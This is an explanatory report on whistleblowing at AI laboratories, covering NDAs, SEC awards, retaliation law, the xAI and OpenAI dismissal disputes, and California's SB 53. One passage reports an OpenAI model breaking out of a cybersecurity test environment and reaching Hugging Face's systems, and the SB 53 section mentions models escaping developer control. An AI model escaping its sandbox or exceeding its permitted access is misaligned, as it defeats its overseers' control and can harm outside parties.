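An employee deciding whether to report acts on what they think the contract allows and what would happen to them if they were wrong. A clause that no court would enforce can therefore silence someone who does not know it is void, or who knows but cannot afford to prove it. The employee may also be afraid for reasons that have little to do with the contract, since the company controls their job, unvested equity and references.

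### Not knowing that the clause is void

Non-lawyers tend to assume that signing a contract binds them to everything in it. Wilf-Townsend argues in *Deterring Unenforceable Terms* (2025) that companies benefit from this mistake, because a void term still affects anyone who believes in it. According to the legal scholar Sullivan, sophisticated companies often use such terms knowing that a court would not enforce them as written. They risk little under ordinary contract law, since a judge who strikes out a clause usually leaves the company no worse off than if it had left the clause out. The SEC's rule adds a penalty, but the $148,000 that Foot Locker paid would do little to deter a large AI laboratory.

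The best evidence on void terms concerns noncompete clauses, which forbid people to work for a competitor and which California does not enforce. Starr, Prescott and Bishara (2020), in *The Behavioral Effects of (Unenforceable) Contracts*, used data on 11,500 people in the US labour force. Those with a noncompete changed jobs less often and were less likely to go to a competitor, whether or not their state enforced the clauses. This is a correlation, and people who sign noncompetes may differ from people who don't. But Prescott and Starr (2024), in *Subjective Beliefs about Contract Enforceability*, offer a likely reason: employees tend to think that even clearly unenforceable noncompetes, including their own, are enforceable.

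*Clause and Effect* (Cowgill, Freiberg and Starr, 2026) gives stronger evidence from an experiment with two competing finance firms and about 14,000 offers of short freelance jobs to recruiters. The researchers randomly left a noncompete out of the first firm's contract, put it on page seven or displayed it prominently. Half of the people who opened a contract with the clause on page seven spent 2.6 seconds or less on that page. When the second firm later offered work, removing the clause increased moves to that firm by 36 to 52 percent. It also increased moves in states where noncompetes are unenforceable.

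The clause had no detectable effect until the first firm sent its former workers a message reminding them of their obligations. Exit papers at an AI company could have a similar effect on an engineer who has forgotten the NDA they signed on joining. OpenAI's leaked release stated that departing staff's older confidentiality agreement was still in force. The experiment does not measure the effect of NDAs, because every contract included one. A freelancer who turns down a short job also has much less at stake than an engineer who reports fraud.

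### Is it a matter for the SEC?

The employee also has to work out whether the concern relates to securities. In July 2026 an OpenAI model undergoing a cybersecurity evaluation broke out of its test environment and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Sayidali and colleagues imagine an employee who had seen the risk beforehand and warned a government body, and conclude it is unclear whether the law would have protected that person. The employee would have known that the model was dangerous, but might not have known whether OpenAI had told investors anything false about it.

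A safety researcher knows the test results but not what the company told investors. Asking the finance team for the investor presentation may attract attention, and the researcher may fear that asking an outsider would break the NDA. Rule 21F-17 covers possible violations, so the researcher does not need to be sure that one occurred. But someone who sees the problem only as a safety problem may never consider the SEC.

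### Equity and the next job

OpenAI's threat to Kokotajlo's vested equity was unusual, but a company doesn't need a clause threatening vested equity to cost an employee a lot of money. Most OpenAI staff work "at will", which means the company can generally dismiss them without giving a reason. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* points out that dismissed staff could lose lucrative future payouts. Employees normally lose unvested equity when they lose their jobs, so even one who knows that the NDA is void has a reason to stay silent.

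Dismissals can also frighten colleagues, whatever the real reason for them. OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers in the autumn of 2026. The company says they mishandled sensitive information (CBS News, *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information*), which the three dispute. One of them, Mikita Balesni, says OpenAI told him it no longer trusted him because he was "speaking too much to third party safety organizations". His account appears in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Koch, 2026), a commentary written with Alex Turner and Amber Scorah, who help AI whistleblowers and are sharply critical of OpenAI.

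Earlier in the year, OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. The company said she had discriminated against a male employee, which she denies, according to Sayidali and colleagues. Neither case involved a known report to the SEC, and outsiders cannot tell who is right. Even without knowing who is right, a colleague with something to report could decide that talking to outsiders is risky.

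### A dispute the employee would win but cannot afford

Sullivan writes that void terms also work because the other side may be unwilling to pay to prove them void. A lawsuit that costs an AI laboratory a tiny fraction of its budget could use up an engineer's savings, even if the engineer wins. In Bloomberg Government's *AI Needs Whistleblowers to Expose Problems as Technology Grows* (2026), two lawyers from a firm that represents whistleblowers write that few workers can afford to risk their livelihoods, even for the public good.

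A company may be able to keep an employee silent without suing. *Non-Disclosure Agreements and Externalities from Silence* (Sockin, Sojourner and Starr, 2022) quotes an article advising personnel managers that a "strong letter" about confidentiality may be enough to get an employee to take down a critical online review. The paper also describes Pariss Athena, who talked on a podcast about the racism she had experienced at a large technology company. She had forgotten that she was under an NDA, and almost as soon as the episode appeared, she asked the host to remove it because she feared legal consequences.

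### Afraid to ask a lawyer

A lawyer could clear up much of this uncertainty, but an employee may believe that showing a lawyer the contract would breach it. That is generally wrong, and OpenAI's leaked release expressly let employees show its terms to professional advisers. But the release also banned harmful statements to "any third party", and an employee who read only that sentence could easily conclude that it covered lawyers.

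The mistake is particularly harmful under the SEC's programme, because an anonymous whistleblower can qualify for an award only by filing through a lawyer. An employee who is afraid to consult one has to give the SEC their name, report anonymously and be ineligible for an award, or say nothing.

It is hard to know how common this belief is, but some staff are reluctant even to ask their company about the rules. *Call on AI Companies*, an appeal for companies to publish their whistleblowing policies, quotes an insider who knew little about the company's procedures and said "it feels uncomfortable to inquire about them directly". OpenAI's reporting channels run through its legal team, according to Transformer. An employee with a question about the NDA may therefore have to ask the people who would defend the company in a dispute.

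### What happened when three states narrowed NDAs

NDAs are so common that their effect is hard to measure. Earlier research cited by Sockin and colleagues found that they cover about 57 percent of US workers, ranging from 41 percent in construction to 70 percent in professional, scientific and technical services. To measure it, the three researchers relied on laws in California, New Jersey and Illinois that stopped companies from using NDAs to hide unlawful conduct at work. The laws took effect between January 2019 and January 2020. New Jersey's covered only discrimination, retaliation and harassment.

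The study used more than 3.6 million reviews that current and former employees posted between 2015 and 2021 on Glassdoor, a website for rating employers. The researchers checked whether reviews changed more in industries where NDAs are common than in industries where they are rare, and whether this gap grew more in the three states than elsewhere. Simply comparing reviews before and after each law would have been misleading because the same states passed other laws against harassment at about the same time.

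Average ratings fell by about 5 percent, or 0.16 of a star. Reviewers wrote about 8 percent more about the disadvantages of their workplace, but no more about its advantages. Mentions of harassment and similar behaviour rose by 22 percent, though only about 2 percent of reviews had mentioned it before. People who left poor ratings also became less likely to hide their job title, which suggests they were less afraid of retaliation. The Upjohn Institute's *How broad non-disclosure agreements leave job seekers in the dark* (2026) reports that the published version of the study found slightly larger effects, with ratings down 6 percent and mentions of harassment up 24 percent.

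The researchers believe people were reporting more bad experiences, not having more of them. That seems right, since a law that makes misconduct harder to hide is unlikely to increase it.

Complaints to government agencies are more like an SEC tip than the reviews are. Sexual harassment charges filed with the federal Equal Employment Opportunity Commission rose by 26 percent, although even before the new laws an NDA generally could not lawfully prevent them. This would fit the idea that void terms silence people, but the evidence is weaker than for the reviews. The researchers had no industry figures for these charges, and the increase among women was too uncertain to rule out chance. Complaints about workplace safety also rose, but chance could explain that increase, and the pandemic had given people more reasons to complain.

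*Employee Non-Disclosure Agreements and Corporate News* (Holstead, Huang and Pinto, 2025) found that after states weakened NDAs about misconduct, the press published more news about the affected companies than about others. The articles became more negative and moved share prices more. Most of the additional news was about non-financial subjects such as legal problems, which suggests that investors care about some of the information that NDAs suppress.

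These results make it very likely that NDAs suppress criticism, but the results are harder to apply to AI laboratories. Glassdoor reviews are anonymous and mostly about working conditions, while a report about a dangerous model may contain technical secrets that only a few people know. The state laws protected workers from retaliation too, so the studies cannot separate fear of the contract from fear of dismissal. The effect could be larger at a laboratory, because staff have more equity to lose, or smaller, because they can more easily pay for legal advice. California's law was already in force when OpenAI's staff were signing the exit agreement in 2023 and 2024, but it covered unlawful acts in the workplace, and many of the risks that worried staff were not unlawful.

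### What AI employees say

Surveys of AI employees could answer part of this question, but there is little good data yet. *AI Workers Are Staying Silent on Safety in Meetings* (Mousicos, 2026) reports a Movchan Agency survey in which 82 percent of AI workers said they had kept quiet in an internal meeting about a safety, capability or accuracy concern because raising it felt professionally risky. Asked why, 42 percent mentioned fear of an industry blacklist and 40 percent fear of losing equity or vesting.

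The survey covered "AI workers", a much broader group than the staff of leading laboratories, and a concern about accuracy may be quite minor. It also asked about meetings inside the company, where an NDA does not normally stop anyone from speaking. If the answers are honest, worries about money and reputation can silence people even without a contract. Nearly a quarter of the respondents thought their company overstated what its AI could do. Some of those overstatements may have reached investors, which could interest the SEC.

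AIWI, working with Coventry University, is running a more relevant survey. It has invited staff at Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic and Meta to say anonymously what stops them from speaking up. AIWI has promised a report but does not appear to have published any results as of December 2026. Because people choose whether to take part, the results may miss the most frightened employees or give too much weight to those with a grievance.

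### Is a $5 million award worth the risk?

Suppose an engineer at an AI company expects that a report to the SEC could bring a $5 million award in five years. Discounted at 5 percent a year to allow for the wait, the award is worth about $3.9 million today. The engineer also sees a 50 percent chance of losing $2 million in equity, which is an expected loss of $1 million, and expects another $200,000 in costs such as legal fees and time without pay. Call the chance of an award *p*. In purely financial terms, reporting pays if:

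*p* × $3.9 million > $1.2 million

The chance of an award therefore has to be more than about 31 percent. The table changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumption | Award in today's money | Expected loss | Chance of an award needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | $3.9 million | $1.2 million | 31 percent |
| The award takes ten years | $3.1 million | $1.2 million | 39 percent |
| The award is $2.4 million, the average for fiscal 2026 | $1.9 million | $1.2 million | 64 percent |
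| The engineer is certain to lose the equity | $3.9 million | $2.2 million | 56 percent |
| The chance of losing the equity is 10 percent | $3.9 million | $0.4 million | 10 percent |
| There is no securities violation | Nothing | $1.2 million | No chance is high enough |

With the original costs, an award below about $1.5 million would not be worth the risk even if the engineer were certain to get it. Lawyers' fees and taxes on the award would raise all these thresholds.

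The last row describes an engineer who reports that a model is dangerous when the company has told investors the truth about it. The SEC has no case, so it pays nothing, but the engineer could lose just as much as someone who exposed a fraud. Raising the possible award from $5 million to $50 million would not help, because the engineer could not receive it.

The calculation probably understates how frightening the decision is, since most people would not treat a 50 percent chance of losing $2 million as equal to a certain loss of $1 million, especially if the equity is most of what they own. But it also leaves out the risks of staying silent. If the company is committing fraud, its shares may be worth far less than $2 million once someone else exposes it, and an engineer who waits may also lose the award to a colleague who reports first.

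### Why 48 awards from 15,000 tips is not a personal probability

In fiscal 2025 the SEC granted awards to 48 people and received roughly 15,000 tips, excluding those from two people who file thousands. The ratio is about 0.3 percent, roughly a hundredth of the 31 percent that the engineer needs. If that were the chance of an award, hardly anyone would report for the money.

But most of the 48 had sent their tips in earlier years, and the 15,000 tips include vague suspicions and complaints about lost investments. Nobody outside the SEC knows how many of the tips and awards involved insiders with documents. If such insiders sent only 500 of the tips and won all 48 awards, their success rate would be nearly 10 percent.

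An engineer would do better to estimate each step separately. If there is a 60 percent chance that the SEC investigates, then a 50 percent chance that it wins and collects enough for a $5 million award, and then an 80 percent chance that the engineer qualifies, the overall chance is 24 percent. These figures are invented and fairly optimistic, yet the result is still below 31 percent. Clear proof that the company lied to investors would raise the first two figures, and a lawyer who knows the programme could estimate all three better.

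### People who speak anyway

Many AI employees do not seem to be making this calculation. The people who signed *A Right to Warn* had no prospect of payment. WFTV's *Tech industry workers urge U.S. government to slow pace of A.I. development* (2026) describes another public letter, which vice presidents at Meta and Google supported. Signing a letter about policy is safer than reporting an employer, since it need not reveal anything confidential, but it still shows that some senior staff will criticise their industry without being paid.

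Beri and Baker (2026) assembled a set of whistleblower cases to guide the design of an AI whistleblower programme. They found that moral motives were surprisingly common, though often mixed with others. Four of the whistleblowers, or 13 percent, received death threats for speaking out. Because the dataset includes only people who spoke, it cannot show how many others with equally strong consciences stayed silent.

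The engineer's calculation can also include conscience. If the engineer would give up $1.2 million to prevent the harm, reporting is worthwhile even with no chance of an award. Someone who would give up $500,000 needs only about an 18 percent chance of an award. The award can therefore matter to people who are not mainly interested in money, because it covers part of the cost of doing what they think is right.

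Anonymity reduces that cost. If it cuts the chance of losing the equity from 50 to 10 percent, the required chance of an award falls to 10 percent, as the table shows. AIWI's collection of cases from AI and other large technology companies includes 16 anonymous reports and only six named whistleblowers, so many insiders evidently prefer to stay anonymous. But anonymity works less well in a small team. If only four people saw a failed test, the company may guess who reported it.

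A clear carve-out addresses the fear of the contract itself, and some evidence suggests that people would respond to one. When Cowgill and colleagues released some workers from their noncompetes early, those workers were 20 percent more likely to apply for a job with a competitor than workers still waiting for release. In the Glassdoor study, news coverage of NDAs explained roughly a fifth of the fall in ratings, which suggests that hearing about their rights helps people. An AI company could put the carve-out in its exit letter, when departing staff are most likely to be thinking about their obligations. This would help an engineer who fears a lawsuit much more than one who fears that no other laboratory will hire them.

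## What protects an employee who reports from dismissal, lawsuits and exposure?

Two federal laws forbid employers to punish people for reporting securities fraud: Section 21F, added by the Dodd-Frank Act, and Section 806 of Sarbanes-Oxley. Neither normally protects someone at a private AI company who has told only a manager. The Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 gives people immunity from trade secret claims when they report suspected violations of law to the government in confidence. But a company may still sue on other grounds, and colleagues may guess who sent a tip.

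### How the two retaliation laws differ

The table compares the two laws, mostly as they appear in the U.S. Code.

| | Section 21F | Sarbanes-Oxley |
|---|---|---|
| Employers covered | Any | Public companies, subsidiaries and affiliates in their consolidated accounts, and their contractors |
| Who must receive the report | The SEC | A supervisor, a company investigator, a federal agency or Congress |
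| Where the employee complains | Federal court | The Labor Department, then federal court if there is no final decision within 180 days |
| Deadline | Six years after the retaliation, or three years after the employee should have known the key facts, with a limit of ten years | 180 days after the retaliation, or after the employee learned of it |
| What the employee must prove | The employer acted "because of" the report | The report was a contributing factor |
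| Remedies | Reinstatement, double back pay, legal costs | Reinstatement, back pay, legal costs, other special damages |
| Advance agreement to arbitrate | Can be binding | Not binding |

An engineer dismissed on 1 March has until 28 August to file a complaint under Sarbanes-Oxley, but would have years under Section 21F. The Sarbanes-Oxley deadline is easy to miss because the engineer could spend the months before it looking for another job.

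Section 21F also provides more for lost wages. If the engineer loses two years of work at $400,000 a year, back pay is $800,000 under Sarbanes-Oxley and $1.6 million under Section 21F, plus interest. But some appeals courts have read "special damages" in Sarbanes-Oxley to include emotional distress, which Section 21F does not mention. That could matter to someone whose reputation is so damaged that no other laboratory will hire them.

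Federal appeals courts in New York and Philadelphia have held that employers can send Section 21F claims to arbitration if the employee agreed to it beforehand. A different law makes an exception for disputes involving alleged sexual harassment, which can stay in court. In November 2026 the Ninth Circuit, whose territory includes California, let eight former SpaceX employees use that exception to sue over their dismissals, according to Law360's *9th Circ. Says SpaceX Firing Fight Can Stay Out Of Arbitration*. They had complained about Musk's sexually charged social media posts. The exception would not help an engineer dismissed for reporting a failed safety test.

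### Why the SEC has to hear about it first

In *Digital Realty*, the Supreme Court limited Section 21F's protection to people who have reported to the SEC. The government had objected that this would leave auditors and lawyers unprotected, because they often have to raise problems inside the company before reporting elsewhere. The Court replied that Section 21F would protect them as soon as they had also told the SEC.

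In the U.S. Supreme Court's *Digital Realty Trust, Inc. v. Somers*, Justice Ginsburg explained that Section 21F can protect an employee who has reported to both the SEC and a manager, even if the employer retaliates only because of the internal report and does not know about the one to the SEC. The employee does not have to tell the company about the SEC report to gain this protection, but has to file it before being dismissed.

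### Telling only a manager

If an engineer tells only a manager that a presentation to investors misstates a model's test results, Section 21F does not apply. At a listed company such as Anthropic, Sarbanes-Oxley still protects the engineer, who needs only a reasonable belief that the presentation is fraudulent, even if that belief turns out to be wrong.

At OpenAI, which is still private, neither law would normally protect the engineer. They could gain Section 21F's protection by filing a TCR that evening, but that would not cover a dismissal that afternoon. Until they file, they would have to rely on state law. Debevoise's *Preparing for AI Whistleblowers* (2026) points to sections 1102.5 and 98.6 of California's Labor Code and section 740 of New York's Labor Law as possible grounds for a claim.

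Sarbanes-Oxley covers some private firms because of their ties to a public company. Staff at xAI are probably covered because its parent, SpaceX, listed its shares in June 2026. The Supreme Court also held in *Lawson v. FMR* (2014) that the Act protects employees of a public company's private contractors. That may help someone at a firm that tests models for a publicly traded AI lab, but courts have disagreed about how far the ruling applies when the fraud is unrelated to the contractor's work.

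### Fourteen years of *Murray v. UBS*

Under Sarbanes-Oxley, the employee has to show that the report was a contributing factor in the dismissal. The employer then loses unless it proves by clear and convincing evidence, a demanding standard, that it would have dismissed them anyway. Section 21F doesn't have this two-stage test, so retaliation is probably harder to prove under it.

Trevor Murray's case depended on the meaning of "contributing factor." Murray wrote research on mortgage-backed securities for the Swiss bank UBS, and SEC rules required him to work independently of the bank's traders. In December 2011 and January 2012, he told a supervisor that two traders were pressing him to support their business strategies. UBS dismissed him about a month after the second report. The bank said it was cutting jobs for financial reasons, but a jury found for Murray in 2017 and awarded him $903,300.

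The Second Circuit, an appeals court, threw out the verdict because the judge had not told the jury to look for "retaliatory intent". The Supreme Court reversed that decision in 2024, holding that a whistleblower does not have to prove that the employer felt hostility. An AI company that dismisses a researcher for reporting fraud is therefore liable even if the manager believed the researcher would be happier elsewhere.

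The Second Circuit overturned the verdict in *Murray v. UBS Sec., LLC* (2025). The trial judge had told the jury that it was enough for the report to have "tended to affect in any way" the bank's decision. Two of the three appeals judges held that this was too broad, because the report must actually have helped cause the dismissal. They gave the example of a company that asks its lawyers about the risk of a lawsuit before it dismisses a whistleblower. The report has "affected" how the dismissal happened, even if it was not part of the reason for it.

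The distinction is sound, but it probably would not have changed many jurors' minds. Because of it, UBS no longer owed Murray the award or $1.77 million in legal fees, according to Insurance Journal's *UBS Whistleblower Verdict Thrown Out Despite Supreme Court Win* (2025). On 24 November 2025, the Supreme Court refused his request to step in again (SCOTUSblog's *Murray v. UBS Securities, LLC*). A judge ordered a full retrial in February 2026. Murray, who had first sued in 2012, then settled with UBS, and the judge dismissed the case on 12 March (Law360's *Murray v. UBS Securities, LLC et al*).

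According to ABA Banking Journal (2025), Murray argued that the 2025 ruling made the Second Circuit an outlier and stopped whistleblowers from relying on evidence such as close timing and the employer's knowledge of the report. The Second Circuit itself partly supported the first point by listing decisions from ten other appeals courts, including the Ninth Circuit, that used the looser wording. But it said that none of those decisions had considered whether the wording was suitable for a jury, and that most concerned other whistleblower laws. An engineer suing in California may therefore face an easier test than one suing in New York, though this is uncertain because the Ninth Circuit's decision concerned railway workers.

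The 2024 ruling still stands everywhere. Timing can matter under both rulings, but an employee who also has a message in which a manager complains about the report will have a much stronger case than one who has only suspicious timing.

### Devin Kim's suit against xAI

Devin Kim, an engineer, joined xAI in April 2024, when it had about 30 employees. He sued xAI and SpaceX in a California state court on 9 June 2026, three days before SpaceX was due to list its shares. *Complaint Kim v. xAI and SpaceX* (2026), filed by his lawyers, Sanford Heisler Sharp McKnight, alleges that xAI dismissed him for raising safety concerns about its chatbot, Grok.

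Kim says that, starting in December 2024, he warned colleagues that xAI was putting too little into safety and that Grok might help people make bombs or biological weapons. He later studied whether Grok treated racial groups differently, and in August 2025 he sent a report on discrimination to xAI's legal department. According to Kim, his supervisor, the co-founder Jimmy Ba, called AI safety "useless" and once said that "AI will kill us all anyway". Kim planned to present his findings to xAI's leaders in the week of 15 September. That Monday evening, Ba told him the project was "not working out" and dismissed him. A personnel officer took his laptop, cut off his access to company systems and escorted him out.

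These are allegations from one side. Claims Journal's *xAI Accused of Illegally Firing Engineer Who Raised Safety Concerns* (2026) reports that xAI and SpaceX did not immediately respond to requests for comment. As of December 2026, no court appears to have ruled on the claims, and neither company appears to have answered them publicly.

The timing helps Kim's case, and so does his claim that Ba kept changing the reason for the dismissal. But xAI could point out that Kim had complained for nine months before losing his job. Kim also says that Musk wanted proper safety testing and that Ba ignored him, which makes it harder to portray the whole company as hostile to safety. Kim's main supporter in the story is Dan Hendrycks, xAI's safety adviser, who argued with Ba over the dismissal. Hendrycks co-founded the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit that named Kim its president shortly before he sued.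 A jury would want to know about that connection, though it does not make Hendrycks's account false.

Kim brought no claim under either federal law, probably because neither fits his case. He describes reporting only to people at xAI, so *Digital Realty* rules out a claim under Section 21F. xAI was private when it dismissed him, and the 180-day deadline for a Sarbanes-Oxley complaint passed in March 2026, before SpaceX went public. His complaints were not about misleading investors either. Even under California law, he has to show that he reasonably believed he was disclosing a violation, so his lawyers connect his warnings to laws on weapons information, consumer protection and discrimination. He also alleges that xAI dismissed him partly to stop his equity from vesting.

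### OpenAI's dismissal of a safety executive

OpenAI dismissed Ryan Beiermeister, a senior safety executive, in early January 2026 after a leave of absence. She had opposed the company's plan to allow sexual content in ChatGPT, according to Landymore's *OpenAI Fires Top Safety Exec Who Opposed ChatGPT’s “Adult Mode”*. OpenAI says it dismissed her for sexual discrimination against a male employee and that her departure had nothing to do with the concerns she had raised. Beiermeister denies discriminating against anyone.

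Sayidali and colleagues write that she had raised concerns about child safety and that almost no one could prove the dismissal was retaliation. The second claim is probably right for outsiders, because the dispute depends on what the male employee alleged, how OpenAI investigated it and what her managers wrote about her objections, none of which is public. An employer has to deal with a credible discrimination complaint, whoever it is about, but could also use it as a convenient reason to remove a critic. Neither account appears to have been tested in court as of December 2026.

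Even if OpenAI had been a listed company, Beiermeister would probably have had no federal claim, because objecting to a product because it may harm children is not a report of securities fraud. If OpenAI had been listed and she had reported a fraud on investors, she would have needed to show only that her report contributed to the dismissal. OpenAI would then have had to prove that it would have dismissed her over the discrimination complaint alone.

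### What a company can sue for

An employee who keeps their job, or has already left, may still be sued. The simplest claim is breach of contract. The company could seek damages, an order to stop talking and, if the contract allows it, the return of severance pay. Rule 21F-17 should block such a claim over a report to the SEC, but not one over a conversation with a journalist.

A trade secret claim can be more frightening because it does not depend on a contract and can involve much more money. Federal law covers acquiring a secret by improper means, as well as disclosing or using it without consent. The *Notice of Questions for Hearing* from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California discussed these definitions in xAI's case against OpenAI. If the misuse was wilful and malicious, a court can triple the damages and add legal fees. Stealing trade secrets can also be a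 crime.

AI and technology companies do sue over trade secrets, though the prominent recent cases are about competition. xAI accused OpenAI of obtaining secrets through former xAI employees, but a judge dismissed the case in June 2026 because xAI had not plausibly alleged that OpenAI knowingly obtained or used the information (Law360, *Judge Tosses XAI Trade Secret Case Against OpenAI*). In July, Apple sued OpenAI and named two former Apple employees as defendants (Law360, *Apple Sues OpenAI Over Alleged Trade Secret Theft*). Engineers who read about these cases will see that a company can sue them personally.

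### Immunity for confidential reports

The Defend Trade Secrets Act gives a person immunity from civil and criminal liability under federal and state trade secret law for disclosing a trade secret in confidence to a federal, state or local official, or to a lawyer, solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. The immunity also covers trade secrets in court papers filed under seal, so an employee can use them in a retaliation case.

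An engineer may therefore show a lawyer a confidential test report to ask whether the company has deceived investors, and the lawyer may send it to the SEC. The engineer does not have to be certain that anyone broke the law. But the immunity does not cover giving the report to a newspaper or an outside safety group. It also does not cover warning an official that a model is dangerous if the engineer does not suspect a violation.

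Employers must mention the immunity in any trade secret contract with an employee or contractor, or refer to a policy document that explains it. An employer that does neither can still sue that person, but cannot recover the extra damages or its legal fees.

The immunity applies only to trade secret law. The Act defeats the trade secret claim whether the engineer sends the test report to the SEC or to a state AI regulator. Rule 21F-17 should also defeat the contract claim if the report goes to the SEC, but it does not help if the report goes to the state regulator. The Act does not protect otherwise unlawful conduct such as breaking into a computer system, so an engineer who used a colleague's password to get the report could be liable for that.

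Immunity may not end a lawsuit quickly either. In *Unum Group v. Loftus* (2016), an insurer sued an employee who had taken documents and given them to his lawyer. He said he was reporting wrongdoing, but a federal judge in Massachusetts refused to dismiss the case because the court did not yet know what the documents contained or how he planned to use them. The judge also ordered him to return the documents.

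### Taking documents

Courts are generally more lenient with employees who copy a few relevant documents than with those who copy everything. In *Cafasso v. General Dynamics C4 Systems* (2011), an employee who suspected a fraud on the government copied about 11 gigabytes of company files, including trade secrets, lawyers' advice and sensitive government information. The Ninth Circuit upheld the company's claim for breach of her confidentiality agreement. The court did not decide whether whistleblowers have a general right to take documents, but said that anyone claiming one would have to explain why they reasonably needed what they took.

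Charles Erhart, an internal auditor at a California bank, copied documents that he said showed wrongdoing, and the bank sued him. In 2017 a federal judge refused to reject his whistleblower defences without a trial, because protecting whistleblowers might outweigh enforcing the bank's contract with him. The judge wanted to know what Erhart had taken and why, including whether he had reason to fear that someone would destroy the evidence.

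An engineer who has a single e-mail showing that an executive knew about a false claim is in a fairly strong position, especially if they received it in the normal course of work, unlike someone who downloads a whole project folder on their last day. Copying files can also give the company an independent reason for dismissal. If the company discovers the copying only after illegally dismissing the person, a court may still end back pay from the date of discovery and refuse reinstatement.

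The SEC can demand documents from a company, so a whistleblower does not have to supply them all. A tip that names a report, its date and the system where the company keeps it may be nearly as useful as a copy. But the company might delete the report before the SEC asks for it.

### Model weights are not like e-mails

An e-mail is valuable to the SEC for what it shows about the company, and if a hacker steals a copy from an engineer's home computer, the company may be embarrassed. Stolen model weights can do more harm because they are valuable to anyone who can run the model. If the model can attack banks, for example, the theft may harm people who had nothing to do with the dispute, and the company cannot get the weights back.

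The SEC seldom needs a model's weights to prove that a company lied about the model. Test results, messages about them and the presentation to investors would normally be enough. That weakens any argument that taking the weights was reasonably necessary, and a court may doubt that someone who took them did so "solely" to report a violation. If investigators need to examine the model, they can arrange to test it on the company's computers.

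Security details are harder to handle because they can be the evidence. Suppose a company tells investors that nobody outside a small team can access its model weights, but an engineer knows of a flaw that lets any contractor download them. The SEC needs to know that the flaw exists, but it doesn't need instructions for exploiting it. Government systems can also be breached, as when hackers broke into the SEC's database of company filings in 2016. The engineer could describe the flaw in general terms and offer to explain the rest in person.

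Companies should not use this caution as an excuse for secrecy. They could label almost any embarrassing safety report as sensitive, but disclosing that a model failed a test usually poses little danger.

### How a whistleblower's name gets out

The SEC must keep a whistleblower's identity confidential, but it may share that information with the Justice Department, state regulators and foreign authorities. US recipients must keep it confidential on the same terms, except that Justice Department prosecutors may present the evidence to a grand jury or share it with potential witnesses and defendants in a criminal investigation. Foreign authorities have to give only the assurances of confidentiality that the SEC considers appropriate.

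A company may be able to identify a whistleblower even if the SEC reveals nothing. Security systems at an AI laboratory can record who opened a file and when, which is a sensible precaution against theft of model weights. If the SEC asks for a test report that only six people have opened, and one of them had argued with a manager about it, the company will suspect that person.

In 2016 Jes Staley, then chief executive of Barclays, tried to have the bank's security team identify the author of an anonymous letter. British regulators fined him £642,430 for it in 2018. Debevoise advises companies to protect an anonymous whistleblower's identity throughout the investigation and, if the investigators learn the name, to keep it from everyone else. It also suggests consulting lawyers before cutting off the access of someone who has raised a concern.

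A lawsuit usually ends an employee's anonymity. Courts have let people challenge the SEC's award decisions under pseudonyms like "Jane Doe", but they are much less willing to let an employee sue an employer anonymously. Someone who claims protection under Section 21F also has to show that they reported to the SEC. Even before any lawsuit, a separation agreement may require an employee to state whether they have filed complaints, as D. E. Shaw's did.

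Anonymity also makes retaliation harder to prove, because a company can say that it did not know who had reported. An engineer who files anonymously through a lawyer and also raises the problem openly with a manager avoids much of this difficulty. The manager's knowledge of the internal report can help prove why the company acted, and the lawyer's dated copy of the TCR can prove that the engineer had already reported to the SEC.

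## What would whistleblower laws written for AI change?

Laws written for AI could protect an employee who reports a serious danger even when no one has broken the law. California has had such a law since January 2026, but it covers few employees, applies only to catastrophic risks, and provides no awards. The strongest federal proposal, Senator Chuck Grassley's AI Whistleblower Protection Act, would cover many more people but would not provide awards either. Congress had not passed it by early December 2026.

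### A danger that breaks no law

Suppose an engineer finds that a new model can take over the controls of a water treatment plant, and managers decide to release it anyway. If the company hasn't told investors anything false, the SEC has no case. The release might not break any other law either.

Federal employees have long been able to report dangers as well as violations. Sayidali and colleagues explain that for employees of private companies, federal law generally protects only reports of specific kinds of wrongdoing, and most state laws protect only reports of illegal conduct. The research institute LawAI considers filling this gap the most important thing Grassley's bill would do.

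### California's SB 53

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, applies to "frontier developers", companies that train models using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Its whistleblower section protects only employees whose work includes assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. It does not protect a salesperson or an outside contractor who finds evidence of such a risk.

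The report must concern either a breach of SB 53 itself or a specific and substantial danger arising from a "catastrophic risk". A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must also be of a listed kind, such as a model helping to make a biological weapon or escaping its developer's control. A chatbot that gave thousands of people harmful medical advice would not qualify, because the injuries would not come from one incident. According to Bloomberg Government, biased hiring software and harm to children's mental health also fall outside the definition.

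SB 53 also bars developers from making or enforcing contracts that prevent a covered employee from taking a protected report to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a manager or a colleague with power to investigate. As under the SEC's Rule 21F-17, a contract can be unlawful even if nobody was kept from reporting. The list of recipients does not include the press or the public, so Bloomberg Government goes too far in describing this as a ban on agreements that stop employees from speaking publicly.

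Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must give covered employees an anonymous way to report inside the company. They must send monthly updates to each employee who files a report and pass the reports to directors and officers every quarter. Without these updates, the employee cannot tell whether anyone is working on the problem.

SB 53's remedies are weaker. A court can order the company to stop retaliating and to pay a successful employee's legal fees, but the law does not expressly provide compensation for lost pay or distress. Someone who reports illegal conduct can often claim that money under California's general whistleblower law. The lack of compensation therefore mainly affects people who report dangers that break no law, whom SB 53 was supposed to help.

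President Trump signed an executive order in December 2025 that aims to block states from regulating AI. An executive order cannot repeal a state statute, and SB 53 took effect in January 2026.

### New York and the European Union

Section 740 of New York's Labor Law already protects some reports of dangers that break no law. It applies to employers generally, not just AI companies. It covers current and former employees, and individual contractors, who reasonably believe that their employer's conduct is illegal or poses a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. They normally have to make a good-faith effort to tell the employer before going to a public body, except in cases such as imminent and serious danger. An employee who wins a retaliation claim can recover lost pay, and punitive damages if the retaliation was wilful.

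The water plant engineer would therefore be better off in New York than in California, unless the danger met California's threshold for catastrophic risk and the engineer's job included managing such risks.

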